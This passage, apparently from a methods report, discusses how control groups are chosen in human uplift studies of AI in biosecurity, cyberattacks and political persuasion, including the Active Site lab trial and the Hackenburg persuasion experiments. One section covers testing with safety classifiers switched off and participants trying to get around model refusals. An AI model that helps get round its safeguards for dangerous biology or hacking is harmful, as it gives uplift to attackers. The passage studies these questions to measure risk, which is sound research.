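The correction gives 10.7, which increases the bias from 2 points to 2.7. If being denied AI instead makes the control group try harder, the corrected figure will be too low. Kelly and colleagues recommend the correction as a secondary check, but their guideline doesn't mention this assumption.

The confidence people gain from using a chatbot doesn't violate the assumption, but the 10.7 points still include its effect, so the correction can't isolate the effect of the chatbot's information.

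Control participants may underreport their AI use. If only 10% report using AI but 25% did, the correct divisor is 0.60 and the corrected effect is 13.3 points. "Used AI" may also mean something different in each group. A control participant who asks a free chatbot two questions at home hasn't had the same treatment as someone who works with the best model all day.

Which figure matters more depends on the decision. An employer who will offer AI to staff, some of whom will ignore it, needs the 8-point figure. A government worried about an attacker who would certainly use AI should also look at the corrected figure and how it changes under different assumptions about morale.

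### Controls from an earlier study

Reusing a control group from an earlier study, as Anthropic has done, saves money, but it means that participants are not randomly assigned to the control and treatment groups. The groups may therefore differ in how researchers recruited them, how well they search the web, which staff they met and how strictly graders marked their work. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that even the same people would perform differently six months later because they would be more familiar with LLMs.

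Suppose the new AI group averages 58 and last year's control group averaged 50. If a control group recruited today would average 54, half of the apparent 8-point effect comes from the year's gap between the groups. With 100 people per group and a standard deviation of 15, the reported margin of error would be about 4 points either side and would not account for this shift. Recruiting more people for the AI group would narrow the margin without reducing the bias.

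Researchers can recruit a small new control group to check whether the old one is still suitable. With 30 people in the new group and 100 in the old one, the estimated difference between them would have a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the check would catch only large shifts. An old control group may be good enough to show that an effect is very large, but not that a new model adds 3 points.

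The same problem can arise within one study. If researchers add a new model halfway through, they should compare its users only with control participants randomised from then on.

### What reporting guidelines ask for

Medical researchers have often described their control groups badly. Howick, Webster and colleagues (2020), in *TIDieR-Placebo*, cite a review in which only 8.2% of drug trials and 26.7% of other trials adequately described the placebo or sham. They suggest researchers see little point in describing something they believe is inert.

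Four medical checklists now cover the control group in increasing detail:

- Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, list 30 items for any randomised trial. New items in this version include how researchers actually delivered the treatment and the comparator, and what other care each group received.
- MacPherson, Altman and colleagues (2010), in *Revised STandards for Reporting Interventions in Clinical Trials of Acupuncture (STRICTA)*, ask researchers to justify the comparator in light of the research question. If it is usual care, they want every component described, so that readers can compare it with usual care elsewhere.
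- TIDieR-Placebo puts the description of the sham beside that of the real treatment, item by item. It asks about changes during the trial, whether delivery went as planned and whether blinding worked. Howick and colleagues also recommend it for usual-care and waiting-list controls.
- Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *ACURATE*, give 22 items for sham needling. These include what patients heard about the sham, whether the same practitioner treated both groups, and whether practitioners spoke to patients beyond a script.

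This detail matters because a single feature rarely explains a sham's effect. Tu and colleagues analysed headache trials and found that the location of the sham needles alone did not appear to explain differences in outcome. They want researchers to describe a sham as a complex intervention, including how the practitioner behaved and how credible patients found it.

There is some evidence that reporting checklists help. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review in which reports were more complete on 25 of 27 items in journals that endorsed CONSORT. But careful researchers may prefer those journals, so this doesn't prove that endorsement improved the reports.

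Kelly and colleagues offer 33 guidelines for designing and analysing AI trials as well as reporting them. The table compares the guidelines with the medical checklists.

| Question about the control group | Medical checklists | Kelly and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Why this comparator? | A rationale tied to the research question | A justified choice, such as no tool, a placeholder interface or standard practice |
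| What did it consist of? | Enough detail to repeat it, set beside the treatment | An interface identical to the AI group's except for the AI |
| What did participants know? | The exact information given about the sham | Consent that covers AI involvement and logging |
| What happened in practice? | Adherence, changes and other care received | Logs of actual AI use, and the model version |
| Who was blinded? | Who, how, and whether it worked | Every role, plus agreement between graders |
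| Who left? | Numbers and reasons for each group | Dropout by group, monitored during the trial |

The AI guidelines are stronger on logs, model versions and grading but weaker on the comparator, since they call for a description without listing what it must contain. Researchers could fill this gap with TIDieR-Placebo's two-column format, describing the chatbot in one column and the search engine in the other. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether following their guidelines improves research, and that small teams may struggle to meet them all.

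### What readers need to know

To interpret a result, a reader needs at least the following information about the control group:

- which tools it had, including the search engine's AI settings and the version of any model
- why the researchers chose that comparator, and for which decision
- what participants knew about the other group and about the study's purpose
- whether the researchers randomised it at the same time as the AI group
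- how many people used AI against the rules, and how the researchers found out
- how many people left each group, why, and how the analysis treated them
- how hard each group tried, and how the researchers measured this
- whether graders and analysts knew who was in which group
- the intention-to-treat result, even if the researchers prefer another analysis

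## Controls in biosecurity and cyber uplift studies

The first well-known human uplift studies in biosecurity, which RAND and OpenAI published in 2024, tested planning and information-gathering, not laboratory work. A few teams then ran laboratory studies. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for example, ran a pilot that compared access to an AI reasoning model with access to the internet alone. As *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* notes, such hands-on studies were rare, and they were very small (ten people or fewer), short, or both.

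That paper describes a much larger trial by Active Site, a research nonprofit. Earlier sections used it for examples of managed laptops and rule-breaking.

### How the Active Site trial worked

From June to August 2025, 153 novices attended up to 39 four-hour sessions at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most were undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. They attempted five tasks, and the researchers told them what to achieve but not how to do it. The three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production) together model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The other two were micropipetting and RNA quantification. The primary outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

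An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to the internet alone and 77 to the internet plus AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The internet-only group could use search engines, videos, textbooks and scientific databases. The researchers blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results.

They also blocked email and messaging for everyone, and let participants read online forums but not post on them. This kept outside experts from helping either group, but it also made the comparator weaker than the internet real novices use, where they can post a question and wait for a stranger to answer. In the trial, only the AI group had anything that could answer questions, so the measured benefit of AI may include some help that people could otherwise have given.

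All participants took a four-hour course on using AI before random assignment, so that training wasn't bundled with access to AI. The drawback is that half of them then found out they couldn't use the tool they had learned to use, which may have added to their disappointment.

Participants knew which group they were in, but the scientists who assessed their samples did not. Participants submitted samples under random codes, and two couriers with no role in the assessment mixed the groups' samples together. The researchers lowered the success threshold for virus production after the study ended, but they had not yet seen which group was which, so they couldn't have chosen a threshold to favour one of them.

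The two groups worked in separate spaces, which made it harder for them to share tips. Each group had both morning and afternoon sessions, which kept the time of day from biasing the comparison. But a problem confined to one space, such as a faulty incubator, would have affected only one group, and randomly assigning individuals does not prevent that.

### What the trial found

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

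| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row is the primary result: four people in the AI group completed the core tasks, and five in the internet-only group did.

The largest difference was in cell culture, but chance could explain it. The p-value of 0.059 given earlier comes from a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit from AI, and a two-sided test would give about 0.1. The AI group did succeed at cell culture about six days sooner on average (p = 0.02).

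The researchers also divided four of the tasks into steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate at 21 of 22 steps. This is weaker evidence than the count suggests because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so a group that starts well will tend to lead throughout. The 22 comparisons are closer to four pieces of evidence, one per task. Using a model that accounts for the order of the steps, the researchers estimated the probability that AI helped people progress at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

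### What the null result rules out

So few people in either group succeeded that the primary result is only weak evidence that AI doesn't help. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9.9 percentage points in favour of the internet-only group to 6.9 points in favour of the AI group. The internet-only group's success rate was 6.6%, so the interval is consistent with AI doubling it.

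The researchers had expected the sequence of tasks to be much easier. Based on pilot simulations, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete it, a difference that about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect. Subject-matter experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The internet-only group's actual success rate was 6.6%. At that rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%.

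The researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A credible interval is the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, if the model is right. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one they had planned. The result still makes a very large effect on a typical task unlikely, at least for these AI models and users.

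A bigger trial with the same primary outcome would be impractical. If AI raised the completion rate from 6.6% to 9.4%, a factor of 1.42, a one-sided test would need about 1,200 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Completion of intermediate steps is a more sensitive outcome but a less direct measure of whether someone could make a virus.

The control group's results were informative on their own. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR, says experts had disagreed about how much novices could do without AI, and that the trial helped establish a baseline.

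### Changes during the trial

The AI group received GPT-5 on day 28 of the study and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. The study had only 39 sessions, so most of the work took place before either model was available, and the results mainly describe models from the first half of 2025. METR counts four frontier models that companies launched during the trial, and suggests running such trials about every six months to check the quicker tests that companies do before each release. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, but most of the costs were fixed, so adding a group with a different model is relatively cheap once the laboratory and staff are in place.

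Secret AI use probably made little difference. Four people in the internet-only group admitted using AI, none of them in more than a quarter of sessions, and another seven did not answer. Even if all seven had used AI, 65 of the 76 people in the group would have followed the rule against it, assuming they answered honestly.

The AI group became less convinced between the second week and the eighth that AI was helping, while the internet-only group became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The AI group's early optimism evidently declined as participants did the work, so an expectancy effect that appears in a one-day study may fade over two months.

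The researchers collected their "baseline" surveys at the fifth session, when participants already knew their group, so the surveys can't show what people believed before assignment. The two groups rated AI about equally useful, at 4.0 out of 5 in the internet-only group and 3.8 in the AI group.

Most biases from unblinded participants, such as hope in the AI group and disappointment in the control group, would have made AI look better, so they can't explain why the trial found no advantage for AI on its primary outcome. Resentment could have hidden a benefit by making the control group try harder, but the two groups reported similar effort.

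### Why AI didn't help more

Many readers took the trial as evidence that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain only through practice. A reanalysis by researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND suggests that bad advice also contributed to the lack of uplift. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the AI group's transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the molecular cloning task. Participants first had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer.

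In the original analysis, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, and 56 of them requested the correct ones. Only 12 succeeded. The other 44 appeared to have failed at the lab work, but many of the 56 had requested several options, only some of which were correct. According to their notebooks, 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method, leaving 29 whose approach could have worked.

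The success rate at the bench was therefore up to 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and handle badly written prompts better. The researchers expect that future trials could find more uplift.

If all 60 people had received correct advice and 41% of them had succeeded, the group of 77 would have had about 25 successes, or 32%, compared with 18% in the internet-only group. But 32% is probably too high, because the 29 people who chose a workable approach may also have been the most careful in the lab, and correct advice wouldn't have made the other 31 equally careful.

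These counts also describe only the AI group. Researchers would need to code the internet-only group's notebooks in the same way to find out whether the models' advice was worse than what people found by searching. The original paper reports that both groups requested correct materials at similar rates, but it used the measure that the reanalysis found too generous.

The reanalysis doesn't change the trial's result for 2025, since those models did give that advice. It weakens the inference that the need for hands-on skill would keep protecting us as models improve. It also shows the value of logs, because without them nobody could have known whether a participant who failed had good instructions.

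### Four times as accurate on a computer

AI appeared to help far more in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Novices answered difficult biology questions and completed coding tasks, some with AI and the internet and others with the internet alone. The paper reports that those with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about three and a half.

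Forty-seven people with science or engineering backgrounds did the coding tasks, usually one each, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without AI. Only ten people answered the question sets, which make up six of the eight benchmarks. They alternated between working with and without AI from one task to the next in a fixed pattern.

Alternation lets each person serve as their own control, so differences in ability largely cancel out. But because the conditions alternated rather than being randomised, participants could tell which was coming next. They also chose their questions from a shared list, although a rule told them which benchmark to work on, so someone could in principle save the harder questions for the days with AI. What people learned from a chatbot on one question could also help them on the next one without it, which would shrink the measured effect. And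 a result from ten people may not hold for others, however many questions the ten answer.

Effort is a more serious concern. The ten earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers, and they could stop once they judged that they were making no progress. They therefore had little reason to cheat in the control condition, as the paper points out, but also little reason to persist. Someone who has just used a chatbot may give up quite early when limited to a search engine. The paper acknowledges that expectations could have biased its estimate and says that no placebo for LLM treatment exists. A weaker model would have been a partial placebo.

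Low effort probably does not explain the whole gap. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the average score was 0.41 with AI and 0.10 without it, and AI models answering alone also averaged 0.41. If a model can answer the questions by itself, a novice mostly has to ask it and accept the answer, whereas the Active Site participants had to do the pipetting themselves.

Long-Form Virology, a coding benchmark, shows how much the measured uplift can depend on what the control group has. The researchers gave every participant the published paper containing the key method. People with AI then scored 0.53 and people without it scored 0.58, a difference that chance could easily explain. The researchers suspect that handing out the paper removed most of AI's advantage, because finding the right source was a large part of the problem. The evidence is thin, since only about 15 people did this task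 and the instructions left out a required section. But it suggests that uplift studies could usefully add a third condition in which participants have the internet and a short reading list. If AI adds little to that, its main contribution is finding the right documents.

The study also compared novices who had AI with experts who had only the internet. The novices did better on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. However, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half on most of the question sets. Researchers making this comparison should give both groups the same time or state clearly that the novices had more.

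### Anthropic's uplift trials

AI companies also run uplift trials, usually much smaller ones, to help them decide how to release a model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that Anthropic's trials with Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons. This contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. The same paper criticises earlier uplift studies for having only about 8 to 10 participants.

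Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model available only to selected partners, includes two more biological uplift trials, one on a virology protocol and the other on a catastrophic scenario. Anthropic concluded that the model was more capable than its predecessors but "effectively similar" for its overall risk assessment. This is a claim about marginal uplift over earlier models, so it could be true even if the model gives novices a great deal of help.

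One small trial can support two very different headlines. Suppose a trial has ten people per group and its scores have a standard deviation of 15 points.

| Comparison | Mean scores | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model against internet only | 60 and 40 | 20 points | 6 to 34 |
| New model against previous model | 60 and 55 | 5 points | −9 to 19 |

A company could correctly report that its new model provides significant uplift over the internet, or that it provides no significant uplift over the previous model. But the interval for the second comparison includes an improvement almost as large as the whole estimated benefit over the internet, so concluding that the two models are similar would require other evidence. Anthropic's assessment also drew on expert testing and automated evaluations.

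Anthropic's use of "2023 level online resources" for a control group, mentioned in the reporting standard discussed earlier, measures total uplift, so it can't show how much one more release would add. Limiting participants to older resources also doesn't give them the skills and knowledge people had in 2023. A participant in 2026 may be out of practice at searching after three years of asking chatbots for help, which would inflate the apparent effect of AI. Participants may also have learned some biology from chatbots, which would shrink it.

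### Cyber studies

RAND has applied the same method to computer security in a human uplift study, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Choosing a control group for a cyberattack study raises some problems that don't arise in biology.

Internet access helps participants more in cyber studies than in biology studies, because they can run a free security tool as soon as they find it but would still have to carry out a biology protocol. A control group that may read websites but not install software would be much weaker than an ordinary amateur hacker, so the study would overstate how much AI helps. Researchers should let both groups install the same publicly available tools.

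Keeping AI out of the control group is also harder in cyber studies, because many code editors now have AI built in and blocking chatbot websites isn't enough. Researchers would have to supply the software and check that its AI features stay off. However, a computer can record whether someone completed a task, so graders' expectations needn't affect the results.

The largest problem in cyber uplift studies is that the human may contribute little. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview could autonomously find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. If a model can do that, comparing novices with and without AI partly measures whether the novices let it work without interfering. In biology, novices with AI often did worse than the models alone, and the same could happen in cyber studies. These studies need a third condition in which the AI attempts the task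 with no human help. If the AI alone outperforms the people using it, their average score understates what a user who delegated the work could do.

### When the concern is a motivated attacker

Participants in these studies are mostly students or paid workers who, unlike the people in the risk model, have no wish to harm anyone. This difference affects how researchers should treat participants' expectations.

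Attackers who use AI choose to use it and know they are using it, so an estimate of uplift should include any confidence this gives them but exclude the control group's disappointment at not getting AI. A determined attacker without AI would also keep going after a bored student had stopped, so a trial in which control participants give up easily will overstate how much AI helps a determined attacker, even if its estimate is about right for a casual one.

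Money partly substitutes for motivation. Active Site paid participants by the hour, plus a bonus at the end, and they attended an average of 37 of 39 sessions over eight weeks. Larger rewards for success might increase effort but could also encourage the cheating mentioned earlier.

Participants' skill at using AI also matters. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model to diagnose a failed experiment. METR suggests that trials may underestimate real-world risk for this reason, and because other people may take months to build useful tools on top of a new model. Yet the Active Site participants who used AI more didn't do detectably better at cell culture. That comparison isn't randomised, and people who were struggling may have asked more questions, so it doesn't show that practice is useless.

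The trial was also easier than reality because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or set anything up. AI might help more or less with those steps than with the ones the trial tested.

No trial of this kind measures how AI changes the number of people who try. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 people a year would attempt a dangerous project without AI and 6% of them would succeed. With AI, 8% would succeed, but 20 people would try because they believe it will help. Expected successes would rise from 0.6 to 1.6 a year, a factor of 2.7. A trial in which everyone has to attempt the task would find a factor of only 1.3. In this example, most of the added danger comes from an expectancy effect that occurs before the trial would start.

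The Active Site trial shows a faint sign of something similar, since more of the AI group than the control group started the tasks. They may have felt more confident, or the AI may just have told them how to begin. To learn more, researchers could give people a description of a hard but harmless project, tell a random half that they would have AI, and ask who wants to attempt it.

These studies also provide little evidence about experts. METR notes that the Active Site trial directly tested only one threat, a novice who uses AI for laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. A trained biologist needs less help to become dangerous, but recruiting teams of experts and defining success at something new would be much harder.

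### Should refusals be part of the treatment?

Public chatbots refuse some questions about biology and hacking. Researchers have to decide whether to give the AI group a public chatbot or a version without those refusals.

Active Site switched off the models' safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges, so its trial estimates what the models could contribute if safeguards failed. In the study of biology questions, participants used models with safeguards in place. These treatments suit different decisions. A company deciding whether a model needs safeguards should test it without them. To find out whether the safeguards are good enough, it should test the version the public will get and let participants try to get around the safeguards.

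A trial with three groups can measure both a model's uplift without safeguards and how much of that uplift the safeguards remove. Suppose novices score 50 with the internet alone, 53 with the public version of the model, which has safeguards, and 60 with the unrestricted version. The unrestricted model adds 10 points, and the safeguards remove 7 of them. The trial probably overestimates the safeguards' effect, because participants may give up after a refusal, while an attacker looks for someone who knows a way round it.

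It is unclear how much refusals slowed people down in the study of biology questions. The paper reports that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty overcoming safeguards. But this figure is based on their notes and answers, and someone can meet a refusal without mentioning it. The AI systems that coded these texts also marked "LLM refusal" for 22% of participants in the control condition, who had no AI to refuse them, and for 25% in the AI condition, so the 89.6% isn't a reliable measure of how well safeguards work. Counting refusals in the chat logs would be much better.

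Whether one model's refusals matter depends on which other models people can use. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a researcher's informal test with a single question. Claude Opus 5.5 refused it on biosecurity grounds, while Claude Opus 5 and four open-weight models, which anyone can download, answered. An expert scored the best open-weight answers at 85% and Opus 5's answer at 75%. One question proves little about the models in general, but the test shows why a trial that gives people only one company's chatbot can make refusals look more effective than they would be for someone free to switch.

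Refusals also change over time. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes regular tests with 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless. The same model can respond differently to the same prompt on different days. In early November 2026, the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. A trial using that model at the time would have given participants a different treatment after the change than before it. The daily test questions suggested earlier for detecting model updates should therefore include harmless and borderline biology questions, and researchers should report how often the model refused them.

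## Controls in persuasion studies

Persuasion researchers usually have to ask people what they think, and people may change their answers without changing their minds. Researchers have used six main comparators to deal with this problem.

| Comparator | What the difference measures | What it leaves mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| No persuasive message | The whole effect of being persuaded in a study | Arguments, attention and the wish to please researchers |
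| Chat about an unrelated topic | The effect of the persuasive content | Arguments and the wish to please, since only one group can see what the researchers want |
| Static message or advertisement | What conversation adds to ordinary campaign material | Interaction, length and amount of information |
| Human persuader | What changes when AI replaces a person | Skill, speed and beliefs about who is talking |
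| AI arguing the other side | The combined pull of two persuaders | How much each one contributed |
| Same text with another label | The effect of beliefs about the source | Little else, if readers notice and believe the label |

### Silence, advertisements and opposing chatbots

The experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* covered 707 political issues and produced 76,977 responses from UK adults. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, the average AI condition moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. The 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive moved it by 15.9 points.

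Some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. GPT-4.5 moved opinion 3.6 points further in conversation than with a message, similar to the gap for GPT-4o described earlier. But the conversations averaged nine minutes and seven turns, so people who had them also spent more time and saw more facts. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Both results make sense if the amount of information matters more than the chance to reply. Researchers could test this by giving the control group transcripts of other people's conversations.

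Comparing two versions of the same chatbot isolates the effect of the one feature that differs, and gives both groups much the same reasons to please the researchers. In the *Levers* experiments, telling the model about a participant's views or background made it only 0.43 points more persuasive on average.

Campaign managers would want to compare a chatbot with the advertisements they already buy. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models against standard campaign advertisements with 19,145 participants. The models were more persuasive than the advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. But voters see many advertisements without choosing to, while a chatbot only reaches people who are willing to talk to it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the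 Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, therefore counted both receiving a message and accepting it when they compared the cost of persuading voters with chatbots and with ordinary campaigning. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, note that most research measures attitude change under "enforced exposure", which leaves out whether people would receive the message at all.

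Hause Lin and colleagues used opposing chatbots in an experiment on the 2024 US presidential election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversations raised support for the candidate the model argued for by about 2 to 3 points out of 100. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs* reports that Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris after talking to the pro-Harris chatbot, while Harris supporters moved just over two points towards Trump after talking to the pro-Trump one. In Canada and Poland, the shifts averaged ten points.

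Vargiu and Nai don't state the baseline for the 2 to 3 points, and the choice of baseline makes a large difference when chatbots argue for opposing sides. Suppose that, compared with a neutral chat, one chatbot moves people 3 points towards Harris and the other moves people 2 points towards Trump. Compared with each other, the chatbots differ by 5 points. Comparing them directly cancels out the effects of time, attention and contact with AI, but not demand effects, because people who want to please the researchers will move in opposite directions in the two groups. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

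### Is an unrelated chat neutral?

When the control group chats with an AI about an unrelated topic, they type and wait as the treatment group does, and talk to a similar machine. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), the control group talked about autumn before answering questions about universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. Talking about autumn may remind some people of heating bills, which could affect their answers. Talking to a capable AI about any topic might also make people worry about losing their jobs to it, and so make them more favorable to a guaranteed income.

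In *Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments*, Porter and Velez (2022) reviewed published survey experiments and found that researchers use placebos inconsistently. A placebo is meant to account for the effects of an experiment's incidental features, which Porter and Velez call nonspecific effects. Researchers who don't know exactly what these effects are can't design a placebo to match them, so Porter and Velez propose averaging over many placebo texts, which they generated with GPT-2, an early language model. In an experiment in their appendix, one group read that forgiving student loans would harm the economy, while the survey software showed each person in another group a placebo text.

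A little algebra shows what this achieves. Suppose n control participants are spread evenly over K placebo topics. Their answers have a standard deviation of σ, and the effect of the topic itself varies with a standard deviation of τ. The standard error of the control group's mean is then

√(σ²/n + τ²/K)

With 1,000 people, σ = 25 points and τ = 1.5 points, the standard error is 1.7 points for one topic and 0.8 for 30 topics. A researcher who used one topic and ignored the second term would also report 0.8 and be overconfident. Recruiting more people reduces only the first term.

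Averaging across placebo topics keeps the result from depending on one arbitrary choice of topic, and it is easy with chatbots because they can talk about almost anything. It doesn't make the placebos inert, however. If all 30 topics bore people, the control mean will include the effect of boredom. Researchers should screen the topics for links to the outcome and report the control group's results for each topic.

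No choice of control topic fully removes demand effects, because only the participants who heard the arguments can tell which way the researchers want their opinions to shift.

An unrelated chat can also identify which people in the control group would have accepted a persuasive one, as in studies of door-to-door canvassing. Suppose 10% of people accept an invitation to chat, and a persuasive chat moves those who accept by 10 points. If the control group isn't invited, researchers can't tell who would have accepted, so they have to compare everyone, and the difference shrinks to 1 point. With a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting that difference would take about 9,800 people per group. If the control group is invited to an unrelated chat, researchers can compare only those who accept. They need about 98 of these people per group, which takes about 980 invitations per group. The invitation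 must not mention the topic, or different kinds of people will accept in each group.

### Human persuaders

The quality of a human comparator depends on what the researchers give the humans. Hackenburg and colleagues tried hard to help theirs. All the groups in the table below argued about the same ten issues. The last two columns are in points on a 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Pay | Preparation | Effect against neutral chat | AI's lead |
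|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | £12 an hour, and £10 for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament | £24 an hour plus bonuses | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour plus bonuses | Choice of issues, three weeks' notice, 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | £30 an hour plus bonuses | 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
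| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour plus prizes | A week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The best persuader in each group except the first won £1,000. The tournament that selected the second group had 1,154 entrants. The coaching tool let debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved someone, and look up what the AI would have said instead. Even so, coaching improved their results by only 1.0 point, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5. (The 4.1 in the table comes from a separate analysis in which AI led the uncoached debaters by 6.0 points.)

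The researchers then tested whether people would donate money. They recruited 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children, and paid them £140 an hour. After talking to a canvasser or an AI, or having a neutral chat, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Canvassers raised 6.6p more per person than the neutral chat, and the AI raised 21.3p more.

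The AI's 14.7p lead over the canvassers is well established, with a confidence interval from 11.3p to 18.1p. The headline claim that AI was more than three times as effective is much less precise, because it is a ratio of two effects, both measured against a neutral group of only 341 people. The interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5p to 11.6p. If the lead is held at 14.7p, the AI would be about eleven times as effective as the canvassers at the low end of that interval and just over twice as effective at the high end.

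The AI had instructions to explain what a donation achieves, a strategy that had worked in earlier research. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations over their careers, but they usually work face to face and couldn't use their voice or manner in a text chat. The experiment is a good guide for charities that raise money by text message, but it doesn't reliably show whether a charity should stop canvassing door to door.

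### When matching is fair

AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. As described in the first section, an AI limited to human speed and length only tied with the coached debaters. Whether that limit makes the comparison fairer depends on the question. A campaign that replaces its staff with AI won't limit the AI's speed or length, so the unmatched comparison predicts what would happen. A psychologist asking whether AI chooses better arguments needs the matched comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues ran both, which is the best policy because the matched comparison helps explain the unmatched result.

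The slowed AI and the coached debaters were not fully matched, however. Conversations with the AI lasted 6.4 turns, compared with 4.7 for the debaters. The AI also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, while the reported improvement after coaching implies fewer than five for the debaters. The debaters still moved opinion just as far. They may have chosen better claims, or each additional claim may persuade less than the one before.

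Slowing the AI reduced the amount of information it gave, but participants also rated it 7.5 points more humanlike on a 100-point scale and rated its arguments almost 12 points weaker. Any of these changes could explain why its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, although the number of claims is the most likely explanation. Among the 13 human and AI conditions in the first two studies, those with more claims per conversation were consistently more persuasive.

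When the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, AI was no longer more persuasive than humans. This adjustment has the weakness described earlier, because a curious participant will hear more facts and may also be easier to persuade. Randomly assigning an AI to make 5, 10 or 20 claims would be a better test.

The rules also barred the human persuaders from pasting text or typing while waiting for a reply, so they had to compose every message on the spot. This kept them from pasting in a chatbot's answers, but staff on a real texting campaign can use prepared messages. Researchers could let persuaders paste from a file that they had written beforehand and the researchers had checked. Without that, the experiment probably overstates what a campaign would gain by switching to AI.

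### Beliefs about who is talking

Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. They also didn't ask participants to guess, because many people took part several times and the question could have affected later conversations. But a partner that produces 294 words in under a second is obviously a machine. The comparison between AI and humans therefore includes any effect of knowing or guessing that the partner is an AI.

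Researchers can isolate that effect by showing everyone the same text with different labels. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read policy messages labelled as written by an AI or a human expert. Most participants believed the labels, but the labels made no difference to how persuasive the messages were.

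Stanford Graduate School of Business's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which a label did matter. People were more open to an opposing argument, and more willing to share it, when they thought an AI had produced it. Differences in the outcomes measured may explain the disagreement between studies, since people can be more open to an argument without being more convinced by it.

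More specific beliefs about an AI can change how much it persuades people. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had ChatGPT try to correct people's economic misconceptions over three rounds of messages. It persuaded them less when they had reason to think it was politically biased. A study that labels a partner only as "AI" leaves participants to decide whether it is neutral or promotes a company's views, and their assumptions may differ between countries and years.

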